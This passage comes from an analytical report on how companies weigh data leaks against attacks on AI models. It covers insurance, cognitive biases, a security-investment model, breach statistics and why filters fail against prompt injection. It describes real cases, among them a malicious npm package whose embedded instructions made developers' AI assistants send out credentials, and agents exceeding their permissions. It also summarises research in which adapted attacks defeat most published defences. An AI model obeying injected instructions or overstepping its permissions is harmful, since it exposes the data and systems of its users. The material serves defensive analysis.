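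All three belong to commercial general liability policies, which mainly cover harm to other people and their property. Cyber insurance is separate. The law firm Jones Day (2026) advises that cyber insurance, among other policies, may cover privacy and data risks from biometric technology, and that cyber or property policies may cover lost business when an AI system fails. Whether an attack on a model is insured therefore depends on the harm it causes and the wording of the policy. A prompt injection that exposes customer records could lead to a cyber claim, while one that makes a chatbot defame somebody could fall under the new exclusions.

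Some insurers have gone further. Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover directors' decisions, professional errors and the management of other people's money. It removes cover for claims arising from the use or development of AI, including a failure to notice that a third party's content was AI-generated. The law firm Fenwick says insurers are moving away from "silent" cover, where a policy neither includes nor excludes AI. They are adding exclusions more often than explicit cover, a shift Fenwick compares with the early history of cyber insurance.

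Nobody yet knows how many insurers will adopt the ISO exclusions. Joe Lam of Verisk, ISO's parent company, helped write them and told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many were using them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expects rapid adoption but thinks some insurers may charge extra for AI risks instead. No leading court case has settled how judges will read the exclusions.

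Even if many insurers excluded AI losses, companies wouldn't necessarily give attacks on models a lower priority. A company that can't insure a loss must bear it alone, which gives it more reason to prevent that loss. Exclusions could reduce spending on prevention only if insurance also affects spending in another way, for example because insurers require particular data controls. The evidence on AI exclusions doesn't cover that possibility, so insurance is a weaker explanation than established budgets.

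### Do leaks simply come to mind more easily?

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people judged first place more common for most of the letters. Words that begin with K are easier to think of than words with K in the middle.

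A security chief can probably recall several large leaks of customer data but no confirmed case of a poisoned model, which may be why data leaks get attention first. Moore and colleagues' interviews fit this explanation. Most executives attributed their boards' strong support for security to heavily publicised breaches, especially the one at the health insurer Anthem. The executives who lacked support worked at firms with no recent security problems.

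But a publicised breach is also useful information. A board that learned from the Anthem breach how much a leak can cost may have revised its estimates sensibly. An experiment could separate the effect of a vivid story from that of the information by giving all participants the same statistics but only some of them the story. The interviews can't separate these effects, and they didn't cover AI.

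Familiarity alone doesn't determine what security staff fear. Thales found that human error and misconfiguration were the most common cause of breaches, at 28%, yet 63% of respondents put attackers working for foreign states among their three greatest concerns. These findings are compatible, because a state's hackers can exploit an employee's mistake. Still, if staff can worry more about dramatic attackers than everyday errors, they might also fear unfamiliar attacks on AI more than the frequency of those attacks warrants.

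Ambiguity aversion, another habit, is a preference for known odds over unknown ones. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, illustrated it with two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to bet on the known urn whether the winning colour is red or black. No single estimate of the unknown urn justifies both choices, because red and black can't both have less than a 50% chance there. Ellsberg reported how people tended to answer such questions but did not run a controlled experiment.

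A later study, *Experimental Elicitation of Risk Behaviour amongst Information Security Professionals* (Mersinas, Hartig and colleagues, 2015), compared 54 security professionals with 58 students. The professionals came from a part-time master's course at Royal Holloway, University of London, and averaged about nine years' experience. Participants stated the most they would pay to avoid various gambles in which they could lose money but not win any.

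To avoid gambles with an expected loss of $7.50, the professionals would pay an average of $9.81 when they knew the exact odds and amount at stake, and $13.61 when they knew only ranges for both. They would also pay more to avoid unclear losses in the sets with smaller and larger expected losses. The peer-reviewed version, *Are information security professionals expected value maximizers?* (2016), concludes that the professionals don't minimise expected losses and that the way a choice is presented affects their decisions.

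These results contradict the simplest psychological explanation. If attacks on models are unfamiliar threats with unclear odds, ambiguity aversion should make professionals pay more to avoid them. Expertise doesn't seem to remove this aversion. Bocconi University's account of an experiment at a conference in Berlin describes actuaries, who price risks for a living, as just as afraid of the unknown as everyone else.

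Ambiguity aversion could still favour data protection, because the effect of the control a company pays for may be the most uncertain part of the decision. Someone who dislikes unknown odds might buy a data-loss tool with a long record rather than a prompt filter that no one in the company has tested. Mersinas and colleagues' experiment didn't offer that choice, because payment removed the possible loss completely.

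The study also used abstract gambles rather than AI threats, and its participants held a range of jobs. Job position affected how they weighed security against ease of operation, so senior leaders may differ from their staff. No published experiment seems to have tested whether availability or ambiguity aversion makes security leaders put data exposure ahead of attacks on models.

### When spending nothing is the best choice

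A company might neglect a threat without making an error of judgement. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) introduced the standard model for deciding how much to spend on protecting a set of information. The model weighs the cost of additional security against the expected loss it prevents.

The model has four quantities. The company spends z dollars on additional protection. Without that spending, an attempted attack succeeds with probability v. L is the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the probability that somebody attempts one. An $8 million loss with a 50% chance of an attempt, for example, gives L = $4 million. Finally, a measures how effective the control is per dollar. In the simplest version of the model, spending z reduces the probability of success from v to:

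v / (az + 1)

The net benefit is the expected loss avoided minus the money spent:

(v − v / (az + 1)) × L − z

The company should keep spending as long as the next dollar prevents more than a dollar of expected loss. The next dollar prevents avL / (az + 1)² dollars of loss, so the company should stop when that amount falls to 1. Solving for z gives the best level of spending:

z = (√(avL) − 1) / a

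If avL is 1 or less, even the first dollar fails to pay for itself, and the best spending is zero.

Suppose v = 0.2 and L = $4 million, so the expected loss without additional spending is $800,000. The table shows how the best choice changes when only the control's effectiveness varies.

| Effectiveness per dollar (a) | Best spending | Remaining chance that an attack succeeds | Spending plus remaining expected loss |
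|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | $0 | 20% | $800,000 |
| 0.000005 | $200,000 | 10% | $600,000 |
| 0.00001 | About $183,000 | 7.1% | About $466,000 |
| 0.0001 | About $79,000 | 2.2% | About $169,000 |

With the weakest control, avL is 0.8, so the first dollar prevents only 80 cents of expected loss. If the company spent $183,000 on that control, it would prevent about $124,000 of expected loss and end up roughly $59,000 worse off. The threat is just as serious in every row, so a weak control alone can make it best to spend nothing.

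The table also shows why spending is a poor measure of concern. As controls become more effective, the optimal amount to spend on them rises at first, then falls because a very effective control provides enough protection for little money. A company that spends little on prompt injection may have concluded that no control works, or it may have found a cheap one that does.

Gordon and Loeb also consider a version of their model in which highly vulnerable information is extremely expensive to protect. With L at $400,000 and a at 0.00001, spending is then worthwhile only if v is between about 0.1 and 0.7. Their example is a plan to sell part of a business, when so many people know about the plan that monitoring them all would cost too much. An attack that succeeds nearly every time might also be too expensive to prevent. In both versions of the model, the best amount to spend never exceeds about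 37% of the expected loss, and in the version used for the table it never exceeds 25%.

This makes rational neglect possible, but it doesn't show that companies practise it. To test the idea, a researcher would need estimates of *a* for controls against data leaks and for controls against attacks on models, and Gordon and Loeb say there is no simple way to work out even the probabilities of threat and vulnerability. The executives whom Moore and colleagues interviewed rarely calculated returns, and the professionals in the gambling experiment didn't minimise expected losses. If companies are spending the right amount, they probably reached it by judgement. If rational neglect does explain their spending, it should rise when a better control appears, even if the law and the number of incidents stay the same.

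The model leaves out several things that matter for AI. It covers a single period and a single threat, so the company can't learn from a small trial and spend more later. It also assumes that the first dollar buys some protection. But a company may need to hire a specialist before it can test a model, and this fixed cost makes it more likely that the company will spend nothing. Finally, the model assumes that the company cares only about average losses. A company that could not survive a particular loss should spend more than the formula gives, and Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses for this reason.

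L includes only the company's own losses. If an attack on a bank's AI credit-scoring system causes unfair refusals, the applicants bear much of the harm, and the bank may count little of it. In the model, the chance of an attack is also fixed, but real attackers can switch to whichever system the company has left undefended.

The model also leaves out controls that reduce several risks at once. Restricting which files an AI office assistant can open limits the damage from both a careless employee and a malicious email. If the company credits the whole benefit to data protection, its accounts will show the money going to a familiar risk, even though part of it also reduces the harm from prompt injection.

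Finally, the economic model covers only spending on protection, but a company can also change what it connects to its AI model. If no affordable control stops prompt injection, the company can keep its assistant from reading outside email, though this makes the assistant less useful. That decision might reduce the risk more than any security product, but it would barely appear in a survey of security budgets.

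## Do incidents justify putting data exposure first?

Incident records partly support putting data exposure first. Most breaches that organisations discovered in 2025 began with familiar weaknesses such as unpatched software or stolen passwords, and many known attacks on AI systems came in through ordinary software around the model. But organisations are probably much more likely to notice a leak than a manipulated model. A low count of attacks on models may mean that such attacks are rare or that victims miss them, and the published counts aren't enough to tell which.

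### How known breaches begin

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 31,000 security incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, including more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. Verizon, a telecoms company that also sells security services, collects anonymised cases from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and firms that investigate attacks.

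Excluding staff errors and misuse, attackers most often got in by exploiting a software vulnerability (31%), followed by phishing (16%) and abuse of credentials such as passwords (13%). Ransomware, which typically locks a victim's files until the victim pays, featured in 48% of all breaches. Suppliers and other outside companies were also involved in 48% of breaches.

None of these routes requires an attack on a model, and organisations are far from closing them. The US government keeps a list of vulnerabilities that attackers already exploit. In 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of those that Verizon's partners found on their systems, down from 38% a year earlier. A security team with such a backlog has good reason to finish patching before it hires someone to test a chatbot.

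Employees' careless use of AI adds to the case for data protection. In Verizon's figures from data-loss prevention tools, use of unapproved AI services was the third most common risky action by insiders who meant no harm, and its share had grown fourfold in a year. Employees most often submitted source code, and 3.2% of the policy violations involved research or technical documents. Alerts from these tools show that data went to an outside service, but not whether a criminal or competitor read it.

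Verizon described one of these findings differently in its press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026). It put employees' use of unapproved AI at 45%, but in the full report that figure is the share of employees who regularly use any AI on their work devices, approved or not.

### Attacks on AI that organisations noticed

IBM, which sells security products, sponsors an annual report on the cost of data breaches. For the 2026 edition, the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, studied 602 organisations, and more than 20% reported a breach that targeted an AI model or application (IBM, 2026). The share was 13% in the previous edition (IBM, 2025).

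All 602 organisations had suffered a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026, so the 20% is not the share of all companies whose AI came under attack. Because only organisations with a data breach could take part, the study also cannot show whether data exposure is more common than attacks on AI.

The most common causes were compromised applications, plug-ins or APIs (the interfaces through which programs exchange data) and badly configured cloud services, at 27% each. ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop* reports that supply chain compromises were the most common cause in the 2025 edition. IBM concludes that the weak points were mostly in the systems around the model. However, if the percentages refer to the organisations with an AI breach, at least 46% of them named neither leading cause, and some of those cases may have involved the model itself.

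IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) adds that 92% of the organisations with an AI breach lacked proper access controls for AI, compared with 97% in the 2025 edition. These numbers mean little unless one knows how many other organisations lacked them too. Across the whole 2026 study, only 40% used access controls on AI models and data. For a round 600 organisations, with AI breaches at 20% of them, the figures imply roughly this:

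| | Organisations | With an AI breach | Share with an AI breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI access controls | 240 | 10 | 4% |
| Lacked AI access controls | 360 | 110 | 31% |

The large difference between the 92% and the 40% may overstate how well the controls work. An organisation that has just had an AI breach is more likely to judge its controls inadequate, and the two figures may come from differently worded questions. But if even a modest part of the difference is real, one of the oldest security controls also prevents attacks on AI.

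IBM's cost figures suggest the opposite. The average breach cost $4.99 million, compared with $5.89 million for prompt injection and $6.07 million for model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from the model's answers. The most expensive attack on AI in the study was therefore also a form of data exposure. The 2025 edition found a similar overlap, with 60% of that year's AI-related breaches leading to data leaks and almost a third disrupting operations, according to Digital Watch's *AI breaches push data leak costs to new heights despite global decline*.

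Prompt injections that cost 18% more than the average breach would cause the same total loss if they happened about 85% as often. The extra cost therefore matters much less than the frequency, which nobody knows. The averages are also uncertain, because only a little over 120 organisations in the study reported any attack on AI, and only some of those attacks were prompt injections. Organisations may also notice mainly the injections that do serious damage, which would raise the average.

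IBM's average cost for incidents involving AI covers more than attacks on models. Joos (2026), in *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls*, reports an average of $5.33 million for these incidents and $4.70 million for the rest. Those averages give the overall $4.99 million only if about 46% of breaches involved AI, more than twice the share in which attackers targeted it. The category probably includes employees' use of unapproved AI, which TechCentral.ie's *As data breaches grow costlier, ungoverned AI creates new risks* puts at 43% of security incidents in the same study.

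### What investigators find

Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) draws on the security company's investigations and on monitoring of more than 625,000 customer organisations. Its main finding is that AI has made familiar attacks faster, while evidence of entirely new types of attack is "limited rather than absent".

In one case from May 2026, an attacker ran about a dozen AI agents inside a customer's network to write malware and test it against security products. The agents did in days what would have taken a human developer weeks. The same attacker later deployed ransomware and stole data, so the victims' losses were of the usual kind even though the attacker used AI as a tool.

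Verizon reached a similar result with Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Anthropic classified the techniques that 793 malicious users had sought help with. Less than 2.5% of the observations involved a rare technique, meaning one used by at most one known piece of malicious software. In 2026, AI laboratories' own agents also broke into other organisations' systems, but those were attacks by AI systems rather than on them, so they don't support putting either data exposure or attacks on models first.

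Attackers can break in through an AI product without attacking its model. Sophos describes an April 2026 breach at the software company Vercel. An employee had used a work account to sign up for an outside AI tool, Context.ai, and granted it every permission it requested. Attackers who compromised Context.ai took over the access tokens, which let one service connect to another, and used them to enter Vercel's systems. Attackers also used tokens from the chatbot Drift to break into its customers' Salesforce accounts, which hold sales and customer records. Companies could have limited both attacks by restricting what the AI tools could access, regardless of which models the tools used.

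Sophos describes most AI threats as still emerging or largely confined to demonstrations. The exception is attacks on the tools developers use to build software with AI, which Sophos thinks any organisation with a development team should treat as its top risk.

### Do attackers use the methods that researchers study?

Much academic work on evasion relies on gradients. A gradient shows how a model's output would change if each part of the input changed slightly, so an attacker who can calculate it knows which small changes are most likely to fool the model. The attacker needs the model's internal details to calculate it directly.

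Apruzzese and colleagues, from universities and industry, summed up their objection as "Real attackers don't compute gradients". *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) explains that the group could not identify an attacker who did. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the point to software that detects intruders on a network. A real attacker doesn't have the internal details of such a model, and the software isn't designed to answer outsiders' queries. Crude changes that require no knowledge of the model are more practical.

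This is a good reason not to spend heavily on defences against gradient-based attacks, but it doesn't show that criminals avoid attacking models, because some attacks don't need gradients. The man who fooled ID.me's identity check wore wigs, and prompt injection requires no mathematics.

Collections of "real-world" attacks have a different weakness. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews cases mainly from ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI kept by the US non-profit MITRE. Academics carried out some of these attacks without malice, a few of them against products in use. Such cases show that an attack works, but not that criminals would use it. The same is true of EchoLeak, which has no known victims.

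For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who worked directly with AI what access their organisations gave to outsiders. They then compared the answers with what each attack requires.

| Attack | What an outsider must be able to reach | Share of respondents who reported such access |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | The training data | 6.6% |
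| Backdoor planted through training data | The training data and the model's inputs | 4.7% |
| Evasion with full knowledge of the model | The inputs and the model itself | 4.1% |
| Evasion without that knowledge | The inputs | 34.6% |
| Extraction | The inputs and outputs | 35.3% |

About a quarter of respondents skipped at least one of the questions on access, so the true shares may be somewhat higher. Grosse and colleagues conclude that every attack they considered is possible in practice, but that researchers often assume the attacker has too much access. Thirteen of 16 published poisoning studies assumed that the attacker could change 10% to 30% of the training data, but organisations tended to take either a large part of their data from public sources or none. Extraction attacks in published studies usually needed 100 to 100,000 queries, whereas organisations mostly allowed none, fewer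 than 100 or an unlimited number.

These results support a low ranking for attacks that need the model's internals or direct access to the training data, but not for evasion or extraction, which over a third of respondents had left possible. The 6.6% for poisoning also leaves out indirect routes. An attacker could instead tamper with third-party models, which 48.1% of respondents adapted.

The survey can show access but not how often anyone used it. It took place between April and July 2023, before most companies had AI agents. Grosse and colleagues left out people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, and they did not examine prompt injection.

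### Prompt injection in real use

Attackers have used prompt injection outside the laboratory. Sophos describes SANDWORM_MODE, a self-spreading attack on developers through npm, a public library of JavaScript code. The attackers published at least 19 packages with names very similar to those of real utilities and AI coding tools.

The packages installed a rogue server for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI assistants to other tools. Instructions embedded in the attack then made the developer's own AI assistant collect cloud credentials and SSH keys, which give access to other machines. The assistant sent them to the attackers without the developer's knowledge.

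Both sides of the argument could cite this case. Lookalike packages are an old trick, and reviewing new packages before installation might have stopped the attack before any model read an instruction. But once the package was installed, the assistant stole the credentials using access that its owner had given it. Sophos doesn't report how many developers lost credentials, so the case is evidence that criminals use prompt injection, but it doesn't show how often they succeed.

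IBM's cost estimate is further evidence that attackers use prompt injection in practice, because the estimate must come from organisations that reported it. It therefore leaves out any organisation that did not detect an attack.

### Why victims notice leaks but may miss a manipulated model

Organisations can learn about a leak from a ransomware group demanding payment, from stolen records that criminals publish or offer for sale, or from a data-loss prevention tool that logged the transfer. Many cases also become known outside the organisation because of the legal duty to report breaches of personal data.

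Verizon's data collection strengthens this effect. Its latest dataset grew partly because Verizon collected information in bulk about ransomware groups and large public extortion and espionage campaigns. Victims that an extortion group has publicly named are therefore especially likely to be counted.

Verizon calls an event a breach only if someone unauthorised has definitely obtained data. If an attacker corrupted a model without taking any data, that would not be a breach, however much it cost. It could still be an "incident", a broader category that includes damage to integrity. But the asset types that Verizon explains are servers, people, user devices, networks and media such as memory sticks, so a corrupted model would probably be recorded as a compromised server.

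The owner of a manipulated model may not notice the attack. Suppose an attacker poisons a bank's fraud detector so that it approves payments to a few chosen accounts. The detector keeps running, and its overall accuracy barely changes. The bank sees slightly higher fraud losses and blames them on skilful fraudsters. The attacker has no reason to demand a ransom, because the attack is worth more while the bank is unaware of it.

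Prompt injection can be hard to detect for a different reason. Sophos monitors customers' devices, networks, email and cloud accounts, but it may not see data that leaves from an AI service's own servers, as it did in the ShadowLeak tests. Sophos recommends that organisations record and analyse prompts as they would any other security log, partly because this can reveal injection attempts. Without such records, an organisation could receive dozens of malicious instructions and report none because it had not detected them.

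HiddenLayer (2026), which sells products that protect AI systems, surveyed 250 IT and security leaders and found that 31% didn't know whether their organisation had suffered an AI security breach in the previous 12 months. Although 85% supported mandatory disclosure, 53% admitted that they had withheld reports of a breach for fear of a backlash. In IBM's 2025 study, only 8% were unsure, according to Digital Watch. The organisations in that study had all found and investigated at least one breach, so they may have better monitoring.

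HiddenLayer benefits when customers fear attacks they can't see, and its publicity is careless with numbers. The press release describes 31% as "over a third", and the web page *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026) cites research from more than 500 security professionals instead of 250. A respondent's uncertainty about whether a breach happened is also not evidence that one did.

Malware hidden in public repositories of models and code was the source of breaches that survey respondents cited most often, at 35%. Such malware can infect the computer that opens a file without changing how any model behaves, which makes it closer to an ordinary software problem than to an attack on a model's behaviour. HiddenLayer linked one in eight reported AI breaches to agents.

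### How equal threats can look unequal

Suppose that 10% of firms have a leak of customer data each year and 10% have a model manipulated, and that firms notice and report 80% of the leaks but only 10% of the manipulated models. Out of 1,000 firms, 100 would have a leak and 80 would report it, while 100 would have a manipulated model and 10 would report it. Leaks would look eight times as common, although the true rates are equal.

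The true share of firms attacked is the share that report an attack divided by the proportion of victims that notice. The table shows the result for a threat that 1% of firms report.

| Proportion of victims that notice | True share of firms affected |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.25% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 1% | 100% |

A report rate of 1% could therefore mean that attacks are a rare nuisance or that every firm in the country has been attacked. Underreporting would distort the figures further. If firms had to report every leak they found but disclosed only half of the manipulated models they found, the reports would show 8% for leaks and 0.5% for manipulated models, a ratio of 16 to 1.

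The detection rates in this example are invented. IBM, Verizon and Sophos count only incidents that somebody detected, so we can't work out the real rates from their figures. Without the real rates, the argument is easy to abuse, because a vendor can explain away any low count by assuming an even lower detection rate.

Such claims can be partly checked, because large losses give a company a reason to investigate. Attacks that go unnoticed therefore probably cost less on average than those that are discovered. If leaks and unnoticed manipulations were equally common, but each leak cost $1 million and each manipulation cost $10,000, a company should still put leaks first. This check is weaker when the damage builds up slowly or falls mainly on people outside the company.

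### How the route disappears from the record

Prompt injection can also be missing from incident statistics even after a company has noticed the damage. Suppose 100 firms each discover a leak of customer data, and in 30 cases a malicious email had made an AI assistant send the data out. Whether the combined statistics show those 30 prompt injections depends on how the firms fill in their incident forms.

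| What the firms record | Data breaches | Prompt injections |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome only | 100 | 0 |
| One label per case, with the route traced in 10 cases | 90 | 10 |
| Outcome and route, with the route traced in 10 cases | 100 | 10 |
| Outcome and route, with the route traced in all 30 cases | 100 | 30 |

All four rows describe the same events. A security chief who saw only the top row might buy a better tool for spotting card numbers in outgoing email. One who saw the bottom row might stop the assistant from reading messages from strangers, which would directly address 30 of the 100 leaks.

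Real investigators face the same difficulty. Verizon classifies the start of a breach by the first action it can determine. If a victim of SANDWORM_MODE discovered only that a stranger had logged in with its cloud keys, the case would look like credential abuse. The second-largest category in Verizon's ranking of the specific actions behind breaches is "Other", which covers hacking and malware that Verizon knew had occurred but couldn't see well enough to classify. Nobody knows how many of those cases, if any, involved a model.

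The records also come from a period when companies had fewer AI agents. Verizon's cases end in October 2025 and IBM's in February 2026. Sophos cites a finding by the security vendor BeyondTrust that the number of active agents in companies' systems had grown 467% in a year. A company that connected an assistant to its email in the summer of 2026 took on a risk that was unlikely to appear in either dataset.

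## Why do existing controls not stop prompt injection?

A company that connects an AI assistant to its email usually already has filters, a firewall, data-loss prevention (DLP), access rules and logs. None of these reliably stops prompt injection, because a language model has no enforced boundary between the instructions it should follow and the text it should only read. Filters catch crude attempts, but researchers who adapted their attacks got past most of the published defences they tried. Limiting what the assistant can do, which applies the older security principle of least privilege, has worked better.

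### Why a database can be fixed and a model can't

Programs send commands to most databases in a language called SQL. Suppose a shop's website lets customers look up an order by typing their surname. A carelessly written program pastes whatever the customer types into an SQL command and sends that command to the database. If an attacker types SQL commands instead of a surname, the database runs them, because nothing shows which part of the command came from the customer. The attacker may then be able to read or change the entire database.

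Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The programmer writes the command in advance, with a blank where the customer's surname goes. The program sends the command and the surname separately, and the database determines what the command does before filling in the blank, so it treats whatever the customer types only as a value to search for. If an attacker types a command, the database searches for a customer with that text as a surname and finds nobody. This defence doesn't have to recognise an attack, so it also works against attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

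A language model has no built-in way to separate instructions from data. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned about this in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, one of its technical directors. His example is a recruitment system that tells a model to score a CV against a job's requirements and then adds the CV. The model receives both as one series of tokens, the short pieces into which software splits text, and repeatedly predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. If a candidate has hidden a sentence in the CV that tells the model to approve the application, that sentence feeds into the prediction just as the recruiter's instruction does.

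Developers can put markers around the CV or train the model to prioritise the recruiter's instructions. These measures make the model less likely to obey the hidden sentence, but they don't rule it out the way a parameterised query stops a database from running injected commands.

NIST's taxonomy of attacks likens prompt injection to SQL injection. David C considers this comparison dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect a complete fix. He prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into using its special privileges on their behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks current language models are very likely "inherently confusable".

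Even a complete fix can take a long time to spread. Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks did not peak until around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had dealt with the risk. After a decade of leaks, safer defaults made the attack rare. David C fears that companies will repeat this history by building generative AI into most of their applications, this time without an equivalent of the parameterised query.

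### What the familiar controls catch and miss

Ordinary input validation does little to stop prompt injection because an email, unlike a date field, can contain any text. Filters therefore have to judge what the text means. The simplest filters use a deny-list of known malicious phrases, which David C warns against because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. More advanced filters use a small model trained on harmless and malicious examples. Both kinds can stop careless or copied attacks. But the wording of a request to delete a temporary file may not show whether it came from a colleague or an attacker.

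A web application firewall blocks website requests that resemble known attacks, such as SQL injection. It still protects the website around a chatbot. However, an injected instruction can be a polite sentence in plain English, and in an indirect attack it may arrive in an email or shared document that never passes through the firewall.

Cybersecurity Insiders, a research company, surveyed 1,042 security and IT professionals from its own community in early 2026 for Check Point's *2026 Cloud Security Report* (2026). It asked them how effective their current firewalls were at detecting "GenAI-specific attacks like prompt injection". Check Point, which supported the report, sells web application firewalls.

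| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Highly effective | 5% |
| Mostly effective | 17% |
| Somewhat effective | 36% |
| Not effective | 28% |
| Not applicable | 14% |

The report's headline figure of 22% combines the top two answers. It would be about 26% without the respondents to whom the question didn't apply. The answers are opinions, and a respondent whose firewall had missed every attack might not know it. The question also covers other attacks on generative AI, so the 22% isn't specific to prompt injection. Check Point has an interest in a low score for existing tools, because it uses the results to argue for a redesigned security architecture that it sells.

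Among the same respondents, 71% said their firewalls had produced more false alarms since their organisation adopted generative AI. Tightening the rules to catch more injections could easily cause even more of them.

DLP can help even when nobody notices the attack, for example by blocking an email containing card numbers that a hijacked assistant tries to send. It is less likely to recognise a confidential negotiating position that the assistant has paraphrased. It also can't inspect data that leaves from the AI supplier's servers, as in the ShadowLeak tests, and it doesn't stop an attack that changes a record or makes a payment.

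Organisations don't seem much better equipped to stop data leaks to AI services than to stop malicious prompts. In Check Point's survey, 16% said their tools could block sensitive data from reaching an AI service in real time, and 13% said the same of malicious prompts.

Access control lets an assistant with permission to open a file do so whether the instruction came from the employee or from an attacker's email. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) illustrates the gap with a hypothetical agent that pays invoices. The agent finds that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount may be within its limits, but nobody has authorised it to commit the company to a contract. No attacker is involved in this example, but an injected instruction could exploit the same gap.

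Such overreach appears to be common. TechInformed reports that in a Cloud Security Alliance survey commissioned by the security company Zenity, 53% of organisations said their AI agents had exceeded their intended permissions. The figure doesn't show how many of those cases involved an attack.

A sandbox, which isolates the agent from the rest of the computer, has a similar limit. Tallam and Miller point out in *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) that if the sandbox allows email, an injected instruction can still make the agent send confidential data in a plausible-looking message.

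Logging can reveal an attack in preparation but can't block it. David C expects attackers will usually need several attempts to get an injection right, so failed actions by the assistant may be an early warning. He suggests that companies may need to record the model's full input and output and every tool it uses. OpenAI recommends recording who started a task, which agent performed it, what it did and to what destination, and who approved it. It also advises minimising or redacting sensitive content, since a complete log of an email assistant's work would itself be a valuable target.

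Bad actions are hard to tell from good ones because a hijacked assistant uses the same tools as one working normally. Only 5% of Check Point's respondents said their tools could reliably distinguish legitimate AI activity from suspicious activity. Even stopping the agent may not end the incident. OpenAI notes that an access token the agent has already passed to another service can remain valid, so the security team has to revoke it separately.

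### What happened when attackers adapted

Developers often test a defence against a fixed set of known attacks, so a good score may show only that the defence works against those attacks. Real attackers can change their wording when an attempt fails, and two research teams have tested defences against attackers who do this.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Ten were mainly for prompt injection and two for jailbreaks. The researchers, who included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated methods and a competition with more than 500 participants. Against most of the defences, more than 90% of the adapted attacks succeeded.

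The same pattern appeared in different kinds of defence. Two defences that marked or repeated parts of the prompt let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks but more than 95% of the adapted ones. A model trained to resist injections let through 2% of the fixed attacks and 96% of the adapted ones. Three of the four filters failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth, PIGuard, failed 71% of the time. Combining several filters didn't solve the problem. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters worth having because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

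These tests were demanding because the researchers deliberately put no tight limit on computing power, and the automated attacks on filters received the filter's own confidence score after each attempt. A criminal writing to a company's mail assistant would normally have neither advantage. The results show that a determined attacker can beat these defences, but not how often ordinary criminals would.

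*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models against a weaker and perhaps more realistic attacker. This attacker didn't know which defence was in place, could observe only whether an attempt had succeeded, and had a small budget. PIGuard had stopped every fixed attack on one older model, GPT-4o-mini, but even this attacker got 28.0% of its adapted attacks through. Nasr and colleagues reached 71%, so extra resources probably help an attacker a good deal, though the set-ups differed.

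Five of the ten defences had almost eliminated the fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini. The adapted attacks made all five vulnerable again except Progent, which restricts the actions an agent may take. A defence like Progent doesn't need to recognise malicious text, so rewording the text helps the attacker much less. Nasr and colleagues' 12 defences didn't include Progent or CaMeL, another system that restricts actions, so their results provide little evidence about this approach.

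The success of attacks also depended on how specific the user's request was. Ma and colleagues distinguished requests that give every detail ("Pay £240 to this account"), requests that name the action but leave details to a document, and requests that leave even the action open ("deal with whatever this email asks"). Attacks succeeded much more often when the action was open, presumably because following the email's instructions was what the user had requested.

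### How CaMeL separates instructions from content

Researchers at Google and the Swiss university ETH Zurich introduced CaMeL in 2025. Because the model itself can't keep instructions and content apart, CaMeL separates them in the software around the model. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise some meeting notes and send the summary to Julie.

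1. A planning model receives the user's request but never the notes. It writes a short program that finds the notes, has them summarised and sends the result to Julie.
2. A second model reads the notes and writes the summary. It has no access to email or any other tool.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks the company's rules before each action. One rule might forbid sending private data to anyone who isn't entitled to read it.

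If an attacker has hidden an instruction in the notes, the second model may write a false summary. But the second model can't send an email, and the planning model never reads the instruction, so the instruction can't add a step to the program. The notes fill a blank in a command somebody else has already written, much like the surname in a parameterised query.

The rules in step 3 matter because an attacker might corrupt data without changing the plan. If the user had asked the assistant to send the summary to "the person named in the notes", an attacker could change the name. *CaMeLoT* (2026) notes that the rules can block some unsafe actions even when an attack has corrupted the model's plan.

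CaMeL's security makes it less useful. Two papers that propose competing defences, *AgentSys* (2026) and *SecureClaw* (2026), measured this loss on AgentDojo, a standard set of office-style tasks and attacks. *AgentSys* used GPT-4o-mini for the results below.

| Test | Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentSys* | None | 30.7% | 63.5% |
| *AgentSys* | Repeating the user's request after the untrusted text | 14.7% | 63.2% |
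| *AgentSys* | Marking the untrusted text | 35.2% | 59.9% |
| *AgentSys* | CaMeL | 0% | 30.0% |
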